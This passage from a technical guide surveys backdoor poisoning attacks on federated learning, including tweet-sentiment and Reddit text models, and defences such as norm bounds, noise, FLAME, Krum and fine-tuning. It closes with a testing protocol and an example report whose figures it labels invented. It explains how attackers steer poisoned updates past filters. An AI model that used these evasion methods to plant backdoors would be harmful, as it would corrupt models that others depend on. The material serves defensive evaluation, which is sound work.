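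In the 2019 digit experiment, a bound of 5 did not stop the attack. Sun and colleagues kept that bound and added Gaussian noise of 0.025 to each parameter, which weakened the backdoor with little loss of main-task accuracy. An operator can't just copy that figure, because the paper's text gives 0.025 as the variance, which would make the standard deviation about 0.16, while its plot gives 0.025 as the standard deviation. When Naseri and colleagues repeated the test, they added the noise to each update instead of to the average. Averaging their 24 updates per round shrinks the noise by a factor of about 4.9. Depending on the reading, the noise that reaches the global model has a standard deviation from 0.005 to 0.16. One attacker at a bound of 5 moves the model by 0.17 to 0.21 per round in these tests, so the noise could be negligible by comparison or about as large.

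Naseri and colleagues had one attacker in every round and used norm bounds of 5 for the digits, 10 for CIFAR-10 and 15 for tweets. They also tested full differential privacy, which adds stronger noise. All figures are percentages.

| Task | Backdoor, no defence | Backdoor, bound only | Backdoor, bound and noise | Backdoor, full privacy | Main task, no defence | Main task, full privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
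| Handwritten digits | 88 | 37 | 16 | 6 | 92 | 78 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 90 | 26 | 14 | 8 | 84 | 78 |
| Sentiment of tweets | 95 | 43 | 35 | 15 | 80 | 55 |

Adding a little noise roughly halved backdoor accuracy on the two image tasks. A full privacy guarantee reduced it further but also lowered main-task accuracy by 6 to 25 points. Weakening the guarantee on the digit task brought main-task accuracy back up to 83 percent but raised backdoor accuracy to 38 percent. Noise was less effective for word prediction on Reddit posts, where accuracy on three backdoors fell from between 60 and 70 percent to between 55 and 60 percent, and main-task accuracy fell from 20 to 17 percent.

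Noise is also weak against large groups of attackers. When half of 100 clients were compromised on the digits, using noise with the bound lowered backdoor accuracy only from 47 to 42 percent and reduced main-task accuracy by 7 points. Random noise changes direction each round, so it partly cancels over time, while the attackers' updates all push the model the same way.

The server should add the noise itself, because compromised clients can leave it out. Naseri and colleagues found that backdoor accuracy was higher when compromised clients did this than when no client added noise.

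### Filters that compare updates

A norm bound ignores direction, so many filters measure the cosine distance between two updates:

1 − (Δᵢ · Δⱼ) / (‖Δᵢ‖ ‖Δⱼ‖)

The cosine distance between two updates is 0 if they point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. Scaling an update does not change this distance, so a cosine filter cannot detect an oversized update and needs a norm bound as well.

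How well a filter works depends on how the clients' data differ. *FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) compared several filters. FoolsGold, which treats similar updates as suspicious, stopped a backdoor on Reddit posts, where every client writes differently. On CIFAR-10, where clients held random samples of the same images, it left backdoor accuracy at 100 percent. Adaptive federated averaging, which relies on honest models resembling one another, stopped the backdoor on CIFAR-10 but not on Reddit.

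### FLAME step by step

FLAME combines a direction filter, a median norm bound and noise. In each round the server does the following:

1. It computes the cosine distance between every pair of clients.
2. It runs a clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, which groups points that lie close together. The smallest cluster allowed is just over half the clients, so there can be only one, and the server rejects every client outside it.
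3. It computes the norms of all the updates, including the rejected ones, and takes their median as the bound S. Including the rejected updates keeps the median within the honest range even if the filter has wrongly removed honest clients.
4. It clips the accepted updates to S and averages them with equal weights.
5. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation λS to every parameter. The researchers used λ = 0.001 for images and text and 0.01 for network traffic.

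The paper's text describes the first step as comparing updates, but its formula and pseudocode compare whole models, so anyone implementing it has to choose between them. Scaling an update changes the direction of the whole model but not of the update itself, so the claim that scaling cannot affect the filter holds only if the filter compares updates.

In the running example, S would be 1.0 and the noise would have a standard deviation of 0.001. The filter may accept as few as 51 of the 100 clients. If it accepts only 51, an attacker who gets through has a weight of 1/51 and moves the model by about 0.02, the same distance as under a plain bound of 2 with no filter. Wrongful rejections can therefore cancel the benefit of the tighter bound.

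In the tests, honest models made up about 78 percent of those FLAME rejected on Reddit, 76 percent on CIFAR-10 and 40 percent on a network-traffic task. Main-task accuracy usually fell only slightly. Against the constrain-and-scale attack, it stayed within half a percentage point of its level without an attack, and backdoor accuracy fell to zero on all three datasets. Against an edge-case attack, backdoor accuracy fell from 43 to 4 percent, but main-task accuracy also fell, from 84 to 79 percent.

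The main argument for combining the defences is that filtering and clipping reduce the noise the server needs to add. Nguyen and colleagues tested this on network traffic with 40 attackers among 100 clients. Each cell gives backdoor accuracy, then main-task accuracy, in percent.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Noise alone | Filter and noise | Filter, clipping and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 / 100 | 0 / 80.5 | 0 / 100 |
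| 0.08 | 3.5 / 66.7 | 0 / 66.7 | 0 / 100 |
| 0.10 | 0 / 54.2 | 0 / 66.1 | 0 / 87.6 |

Noise alone removed the backdoor only at a level that nearly halved main-task accuracy. With all three parts of the defence, a tenth of that noise removed it without reducing accuracy.

Nguyen and colleagues also tried to defeat their own filter. They gave each of 80 attackers among 200 clients a different share of poisoned data, so that the poisoned models filled the space between the honest cluster and the obvious outliers. The filter rejected only honest clients, raising the attackers' share of the average from 40 to about 67 percent. With the filter alone, backdoor accuracy was 100 percent. Adding clipping and noise reduced it to zero, but these attackers had not designed their updates to withstand either step.

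### Attackers who imitate honest updates

Attackers who prepare for every step do much better. *Hammer and Anvil* describes an attack on FLAME that moves the poisoned update toward the accepted cluster, uses the full norm that clipping allows, and strengthens the backdoor to withstand noise. On CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, two attackers reached 56 percent backdoor accuracy and eight reached 98 percent. The attackers knew every honest update in the round, which no real client would.

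Yang and colleagues' attackers, described earlier, also got through without that knowledge. They reached 43 to 51 percent on three image datasets with only 2 percent of clients compromised and without knowing which defence the server used. But Yang and colleagues describe FLAME as clipping, filtering and averaging, without mentioning noise, so their figures may overstate how easily the full defence fails. Nguyen and colleagues report that another team claimed to have bypassed FLAME after implementing only the clustering, and later corrected the claim.

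Krum has the same weakness, because it assumes that honest updates lie close together. In *Bypassing Krum*, Subramanian, Khan and Islam (2026) built an attack that trains six clean models on the attackers' own data to estimate where honest updates will lie. It then steers the poisoned update into the densest part of that region. With three attackers among ten clients per round, backdoor accuracy reached 100 percent under Krum and 99.7 percent under Multi-Krum, while a simple scaled-up backdoor stayed below 8 percent under both. The attack also sets the update's norm to about the median of the clean models' norms, so an ordinary norm bound would not have stopped it.

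Newer detectors use subtler features, such as the signs of an update's largest entries or how a model behaves when the server makes it unlearn its task. *Hammer and Anvil* describes attacks on four detectors from 2025, including MARS. The researchers did not run these attacks, but they expect them to succeed because the four detectors work on similar principles to the detectors they broke.

### Certified defences

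A certified defence comes with a proof that no backdoor within a stated limit can change a given prediction. CRFL, published in 2021, is a certified defence for federated learning. During training, the server clips the global model's parameters and adds noise to them. To classify an input, it makes many noisy copies of the final model and takes a majority vote. If the vote is lopsided enough, a small influence on training cannot have changed the result. Every prediction requires extra computation, and the clipping and noise reduce accuracy.

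CRFL's guarantee can be too small to matter. Yang and colleagues measured the certified radius, which is the L2 norm of the largest trigger an attacker could add to clean data without making the model's prediction wrong. Under their attack, CRFL could not certify any test image from three datasets for triggers with a norm above 0.0035. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is less than the norm of changing one pixel by one brightness level out of 256, which is 0.0039. The radius grew with more clients and shrank with more rounds of training.

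An image without a certificate may still be classified correctly, so these results do not show that the attack defeated CRFL. They cover only certified accuracy, so an operator would have to measure the loss of ordinary accuracy separately. A limit on the size of an added trigger is also hard to apply to backdoors that target natural images, such as photographs of a particular airline's planes, because the attacker adds nothing to the image.

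Nguyen and colleagues also offer a proof for FLAME, based on differential privacy. Differential privacy with parameter ε means that a change in the training data can make any outcome at most e^ε times as likely, apart from a small allowance. If ε is small, poisoned data can hardly affect the model. FLAME's settings correspond to values of ε from 395 to 4,191, and e³⁹⁵ has 172 digits, so the guarantee rules out practically nothing. The researchers also argue that filtering and clipping reduce the noise needed, but they prove this only for linear models. The case for FLAME therefore rests on its experiments.

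### Fine-tuning on clean data

In fine-tuning, the server lets some poison into the global model and then trains the model further on a small dataset that it knows to be clean. This moves the parameters toward those of a model trained without the backdoor. Fine-tuning addresses the slow accumulation of poison that a norm bound permits, because it acts on the finished model and does not have to recognise any single update as malicious.

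*Hammer and Anvil* adapts super-fine-tuning, which varies the learning rate on a schedule that starts with very high values. In federated models, these high rates often made the gradients grow out of control and destroyed the model. The researchers solved this by clipping the gradients during fine-tuning, which is separate from clipping the clients' updates. They used 2,000 clean images, or 4 percent of the CIFAR-10 training data, which is slightly less than one client held, and found that more data brought almost no benefit.

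The server also has to decide when to stop fine-tuning, and it cannot measure the accuracy of a backdoor it does not know about. The researchers fine-tuned for 100 passes over the clean data and kept the version with the best main-task accuracy. In all 12 cases they checked, that version also had backdoor accuracy below 50 percent.

Fine-tuning removed a simple backdoor planted by one attacker among 20, but it failed against an attacker who embedded the backdoor more deeply by sending very large updates throughout training. One such attacker kept 87 percent backdoor accuracy after fine-tuning, because any change large enough to remove the backdoor would also have ruined the main task.

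### The case for combining a filter with fine-tuning

*Hammer and Anvil* (2025, revised in 2026) generalises these opposite weaknesses by describing each attack in terms of its deviation, the distance between the average poisoned update and the average honest one. Filters and norm bounds work best against large deviations, which are easy to detect or shrink, while fine-tuning works best against small ones, which leave little to undo.

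If a filter stops every deviation above 1.5 and fine-tuning removes every backdoor planted with a deviation below 1.0, an attacker can defeat both defences by choosing 1.2. If better fine-tuning removed everything below 2.0, the two ranges would overlap and no deviation would defeat both. The paper conjectures that some pair of defences overlaps in this way. It also predicts that pairing two defences against the same kind of attack, such as fine-tuning and pruning, will leave some deviations that defeat both.

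The researchers tested the idea on CIFAR-10 with up to eight fully informed attackers among 20 clients. They counted a defence as defeated when backdoor accuracy passed 50 percent. Each accuracy in the table is a percentage averaged over three runs, measured with the number of attackers that defeated the defence, or with eight if it held.

| Defence | Attackers needed without fine-tuning | Attackers needed with fine-tuning | Backdoor accuracy with fine-tuning | Main-task accuracy with fine-tuning |
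|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 2 | More than 8 | 13.7 | 74.9 |
| Krum | 1 | More than 8 | 26.9 | 76.0 |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | More than 8 | 35.5 | 79.6 |
| Norm bound | 1 | 4 | 67.9 | 83.5 |
| Median of means | 2 | 2 | 84.7 | 79.1 |

Multi-Metrics scores updates by three kinds of distance and keeps the 30 percent with the best scores. Median of means splits the updates into random groups, averages each group, and takes the median of those averages for each parameter.

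The first three combinations also worked on unevenly divided CIFAR-10 data and on MNIST digits. With eight attackers, fine-tuning lowered main-task accuracy by about 5 points for FLAME and 4 for Krum, but raised it by a point for Multi-Metrics. Older attacks that were not designed for these defences mostly reached 3 to 4 percent backdoor accuracy, except that model replacement reached 22 percent against Krum with fine-tuning.

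"Not defeated" overstates how well the defences worked in some of these results. On the uneven data, Multi-Metrics with fine-tuning left backdoor accuracy at 37.9 percent, so the backdoor worked on more than a third of the attacker's inputs. That would be a serious failure for a face-recognition lock or a malware detector.

### Where the argument is weak

The argument assumes that every filter or bound stops all deviations above some threshold, so it fits filters that discard updates better than rules that only limit their influence. Clipping breaks this assumption because it shrinks an oversized update to norm S, and if an update of norm S is enough to plant the backdoor, so is any larger one. Median of means also contradicts it, having failed against two attackers who made their updates as large as they could. Clipping and median of means are also the two kinds of defence that still failed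 after fine-tuning, although fine-tuning raised the number of attackers needed against a norm bound from one to four.

A single number also cannot show how hard a backdoor is to remove. One of two updates with the same deviation may last longer because it avoids the parameters that clean training overwrites, as Neurotoxin's updates do. Fine-tuning removed the backdoor in the paper's Neurotoxin tests, but those attackers had not adapted to the combined defence. The paper did not test edge-case backdoors, which clean data may correct slowly if it lacks the attacker's rare inputs.

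This matters for the claim about fully informed attackers because the researchers designed their attacks on the combinations against the filter alone. They argue that this is enough because the best attack on a filter is the largest deviation it accepts, which is also the hardest for fine-tuning to remove. If an attack's durability depends on more than the size of its deviation, an attacker might do better by also simulating the fine-tuning, much as Anticipate simulates later rounds of honest training. The experiments don't rule this out, and the absence of a gap remains a conjecture supported by tests on two small image datasets with 20 clients.

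Fine-tuning also needs clean, labelled data from the same distribution as the clients' data. Many operators choose federated learning because they cannot collect such data. *Hammer and Anvil* suggests getting this data from a trusted client, public sources or volunteers. A hospital in a small consortium could plausibly be the trusted client. For a phone keyboard, public text may differ from what people type, and an attacker could volunteer poisoned examples.

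### Which additions work under secure aggregation

Noise and fine-tuning both work under secure aggregation, because the server applies them after it recovers the sum of the updates. CRFL also works, because it changes only the global model. Filters that compare clients need the individual updates, so a single server that sees only the sum cannot run them.

Nguyen and colleagues built a private version of FLAME in which two servers that do not collude jointly compute the distances, clusters and clipped average. Even with a simpler clustering algorithm, one round with 100 clients and the Reddit model took about six hours of server time. The researchers consider this acceptable for phones, which are often offline, but training that needs thousands of rounds would take years at that speed.

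With a single server, the practical choice is a norm bound that clients prove they meet, combined with noise and, if clean data are available, fine-tuning. Four attackers among 20 clients defeated the closest combination in *Hammer and Anvil*, a norm bound with fine-tuning but no noise. That share of attackers is far above realistic estimates for a large phone deployment but possible in a small group of organisations.

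## Testing the filter before relying on it

A test of a norm filter simulates federated training, adds compromised clients and measures whether they plant a backdoor. Such tests can easily make a defence look better than it is. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 50 papers on defences. About 30 percent used only MNIST digits, on which models resist poisoning even without a defence, and 40 percent used simplistic attacks.

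Two larger studies help with how to test the filter. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, ran 15 attacks against 17 defences in 2,040 combinations of settings. In November 2026, Lian and colleagues used 875 training runs to find out why attacks that split a trigger among several clients seem so strong. An operator can follow the seven steps below in order.

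### 1. Fix the threat model

Before seeing any results, the operator should write down what share of clients the attacker is assumed to control, and whether the attacker controls their software or only their data. Otherwise the operator could easily settle on an attacker that the filter happens to stop and conclude that the system is safe.

If a share q of a very large population is compromised and the server draws m clients at random, the chance that a round includes at least one attacker is

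1 − (1 − q)^m

For 100 clients per round, this gives:

| Share compromised | Rounds with at least one attacker | Rounds with three or more | Attacker turns in 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.0% | under 0.0001% | 10 |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 0.015% | 100 |
| 1% | 63% | 8% | 1,000 |
| 5% | 99.4% | 88% | 5,000 |

The first two rows match Shejwalkar and colleagues' estimates for model poisoning and data poisoning on phones. Those estimates assume that the provider already keeps out fake accounts, so an operator who lets anyone register should test at 1 percent or more. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider an insider at the app's maker a more plausible route to shares above 10 percent. Such an insider could probably also control the server, in which case no filter on updates would help.

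The table does not apply when a small group of organisations all take part in every round, because one compromised member then puts an attacker in every round. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider model poisoning impractical in this setting, because the attacker would have to stay inside a professionally maintained system for a long time. An operator who relies on that argument should record it as an assumption, since a simulation cannot confirm it.

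A threat model that is too severe also misleads. In Zhang, Liu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests with several local passes per round, four of the 20 clients were compromised and all 20 took part in every round. A filter that fails under those conditions may still protect a large phone deployment.

### 2. Give the simulated attacker the bound

The simulated attacker should know the filter's rule and the current value of S, and should send updates with the largest norm that S allows. If the attacker has to guess S, the filter may pass the test only because the guess was poor, and the operator will then overestimate how much protection remains after a leak.

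*Hammer and Anvil* also lets the attacker see every honest update, on the principle that a defence that survives this attacker will survive weaker ones. A defence that fails against this attacker may still stop weaker ones, so if the filter fails, the operator should repeat the test with an attacker who sees only what a real client would.

The attack must also work when there is no filter. Lian and colleagues tested clipping with noise on Fashion-MNIST and measured 66 percent backdoor accuracy when four attackers each used the full trigger, but only 2 percent when the four split it. The defence explains little of the lower figure, since the split attack averaged only 41 percent with no defence. The attackers had trained for just two passes over their data. With four or six passes and no defence, the split backdoor took hold in at least four of five runs.

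Elaborate attacks are especially easy to set up badly. In the CIFAR-10 benchmark, Neurotoxin averaged 25.5 percent attack success across the defences, while BadNets, which simply adds a pixel pattern to training images, averaged 74.2 percent. Zhang, Liu and colleagues attribute such gaps to settings that need tuning for each task. A test should therefore include at least one simple attack.

### 3. Include a rare and a common target

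An operator who tests the filter only against a common target, such as ordinary 7s, may approve a bound that a patient attacker with a rare target can defeat. An operator who tests only rare targets may wrongly reject a filter that stops most other backdoors.

Testing a filter against a backdoor with a very broad target can also make the filter look stronger than it is. Sun and colleagues tried to make a model misread 7s written by 10, 20, 30 or 50 selected people, and found the backdoor harder to plant as the number of writers grew.

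Testing the filter against attacks on overall accuracy does not replace testing it with either kind of target. In the benchmark, norm clipping raised average main-task accuracy under untargeted attacks from 62.4 to 77.9 percent on MNIST and from 57.2 to 65.4 percent on CIFAR-10. Against targeted attacks, most of them backdoors, it lowered average attack success only from 76.7 to 75.6 percent on MNIST and from 57.9 to 54.5 percent on CIFAR-10.

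If the test includes a split trigger, the operator should measure each piece separately. Lian and colleagues found that in models trained on pieces, the strongest single piece produced a median of 86 percent of the response to the whole trigger. After 100 honest rounds on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 model, splitting the trigger lowered backdoor accuracy by 9.6 points when the pieces were close together and raised it by 16.6 points when they were in the corners of the image.

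### 4. Vary the number of attackers and how often they take part

Testing with only one attacker can hide the point at which the filter fails. Lian and colleagues found that adding attackers raised backdoor accuracy in every configuration and every seed, by 7.5 to 83.4 points on average. Earlier papers had compared several attackers who split a trigger with one attacker who used all of it, and attributed the difference to the split. Lian and colleagues added a control in which the same number of attackers each used the full trigger, and found that most of the advantage came from the extra attackers. An operator should also change one variable at a time when testing the filter.

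When the attackers take part matters, even if their number stays the same. Lian and colleagues compared four attackers whom the server selected at random over 200 rounds with four who took part in each of 20 rounds. The expected number of poisoned updates was 80 in both cases. The table shows backdoor accuracy in percent, without a defence.

| Task | Random turns, end of attack | Random turns, 100 honest rounds later | Every round, end of attack | Every round, 100 honest rounds later |
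|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, convolutional network | 92.0 | 67.3 | 95.8 | 30.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing, convolutional network | 94.4 | 79.3 | 98.5 | 43.7 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, ResNet-18 | 87.0 | 53.2 | 92.0 | 32.0 |

The short, intense attack reached slightly higher accuracy but faded much faster. An operator who tested only that attack would overestimate how quickly honest training removes backdoors when attackers take part at random. *BackFed* (2025), another benchmark, reports that realistic client participation exposes failures in leading defences.

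If clients are selected at random, a short test may include no attackers. With 0.01 percent of clients compromised and 100 drawn per round, 37 percent of 100-round runs will have none, and the filter will pass them without being tested. A fixed schedule of attacks avoids this. Sun and colleagues found that attackers on a fixed schedule did slightly better than randomly selected ones, and that the results were easier to interpret. The operator can use a fixed schedule to compare settings, then run a long test with random selection.

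### 5. Sweep the bound

The operator should test several bounds, for example 1, 1.5, 2 and 5 times the median honest norm, as well as no bound. If clipping does poorly in a test at only one value, the operator can't tell whether clipping failed or the bound was too high. This limits what the benchmark's poor results for norm clipping can show, because the paper describes the threshold only as "self-defined" and leaves the settings to the accompanying code.

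Lian and colleagues documented their calibration more fully. They reserved one random seed for choosing settings, including the bound based on attack-free rounds described earlier, and fixed those settings before running the five seeds reported for the main experiment. Choosing the bound on the same runs used to test it would make the filter look better than it is.

Their first CIFAR-10 results also show how a software error can be mistaken for a property of the defence. The code treated batch-normalisation statistics, the running averages a network uses to rescale its internal values, as ordinary parameters, and so applied clipping and noise to them. With this error, the lowest noise level tested reduced the ResNet-18 model's main-task accuracy by 19.9 points. After the correction, the same noise reduced it by 2.1 points, and half as much noise reduced it by 0.8.

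The corrected code left these statistics out of the defence and averaged them across the accepted clients. In a real deployment, a compromised client could then send extreme statistics without exceeding the bound, so the server needs a separate limit for them.

### 6. Track both accuracies during the attack and after it ends

The operator should record backdoor accuracy and main-task accuracy at regular intervals, and continue for at least 100 rounds after the last poisoned update. A single measurement at the end of the attack can miss a backdoor that peaked earlier, and it cannot show how long a backdoor lasts. Of the 19 attack studies that Lian and colleagues reviewed, 12 reported no period of purely honest training after the attack.

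*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026) recommends reporting an attack's effectiveness, its stability over time and the loss on the main task together. They should remain separate figures. Zhang, Liu and colleagues combine two of them in one score for defences:

(main-task accuracy under attack / main-task accuracy without attack) + 1 − backdoor accuracy

The best possible score is 2. A defence scores 1.6 if it keeps all of the main-task accuracy but lets a backdoor work 40 percent of the time, or if it blocks every backdoor but loses 40 percent of the accuracy. The best defences scored about 1.8 when clients held similar data and about 1.6 when they did not, so the test data should be divided as unevenly as the real clients' data.

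Detecting slow damage requires long runs. Shejwalkar and colleagues ran an untargeted attack for 5,000 rounds with 0.1 percent of clients compromised. Accuracy fell by less than 5 percent under norm bounding and was unaffected under Multi-krum and trimmed mean, which discards extreme values of each parameter.

If the operator plans to fine-tune the finished model, the test should include that step, using the data that will be available for it. When Lian and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning on a CIFAR-10 model with only 100 clean images, backdoor accuracy fell only from 87 to 86 percent, while main-task accuracy fell by about 5 points.

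### 7. Repeat over seeds

The random seed determines how the data are divided, which clients the server selects and the model's initial weights, so a single run can make a filter look effective when the attack failed by chance. In one of the MNIST tests by Lian and colleagues, backdoor accuracy averaged 36 percent with a standard deviation of 49 points. The attack tended either to succeed almost completely or to fail, so the average described neither outcome.

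The runs in each comparison used the same clients, data and selection sequence, so chance differences largely cancelled. Even so, if a change had no real effect, all five seeds would show a difference in the same direction by chance one time in 16.

Five test runs are too few to show that the filter stops an attack. An attack that works in 30 percent of runs has a 17 percent chance of failing five times in a row, but less than a 0.1 percent chance of failing 20 times. The test report should give the worst run as well as the average, and account for any run that crashed.

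### A filled-in test report

This example assumes that each round of honest training removes 10 percent of a common backdoor's progress and 0.5 percent of a rare one's. The distances come from the earlier simple model of a long attack, and the accuracies are invented to fit those distances.

| Setting | Entry |
|---|---|
| Clients | 100 per round, equally weighted, drawn at random from ten million phones |
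| Attacker | Controls 0.1% of phones, writes updates directly, knows the rule and the bound |
| Filter | Clipping to 1.5 times the median norm, with a ceiling of 2 |
| Honest norms | Median 1.0 and 95th percentile 2.0, so S is 1.5 |
| Length | 2,000 rounds with attackers in the population, then 100 without |
| Seeds | One for calibration, 20 for results |

The attacker's share is ten times the published estimate for model poisoning, which leaves room for error. The operator set four conditions for a pass before the test:

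- Without the filter, the attack reaches at least 90 percent backdoor accuracy in every run. Otherwise the test is void.
- With the filter and 0.1 percent of clients compromised, backdoor accuracy never exceeds 10 percent in any run, during the attack or afterwards.
- Main-task accuracy falls by no more than 1 point overall, and by no more than 2 points for the tenth of clients with the longest updates.
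- Every planned run finishes, or the report explains why it did not.

The 10 percent limit is a judgement about harm, and some uses need a stricter one.

| Test | Target | Distance reached (0.5 needed) | Peak backdoor accuracy, lowest to highest run | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, one update of norm 50 | Both | 0.5 | 93–99% | Test valid |
| Filter, one attacker in one round | Both | 0.015 | 0–1% | Pass |
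| Filter, 0.1% compromised | Common | 0.015 | 0–1% | Pass |
| Filter, 0.1% compromised | Rare | 0.3 | 2–8% | Pass |
| Filter, 1% compromised | Common | 0.15 | 0–3% | For information |
| Filter, 1% compromised | Rare | 3.0 | 97–100% | For information: backdoor planted |

For long attacks, the distances are the average values at which the distances level off. Main-task accuracy was 90.0 percent without the filter and 89.6 percent with it. For the clients with the longest updates, accuracy fell from 84.0 to 82.7 percent. All runs finished, and backdoor accuracy in the passing tests stayed below 10 percent after the attack ended. The filter therefore passes under the stated threat model.

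The margin for rare targets is thin. At S = 1.5, the average distance reaches 0.5 if attackers compromise 0.17 percent of phones, or about 17,000 instead of the assumed 10,000. Raising S to 2 would be unsafe even at the assumed 0.1 percent, because the average distance would be 0.4, with a standard deviation of about 0.06, and a chance cluster of attackers could push the model past 0.5. The operator can approve the filter at S = 1.5 for phones that pass strict device checks, but not for a system that anyone can join.
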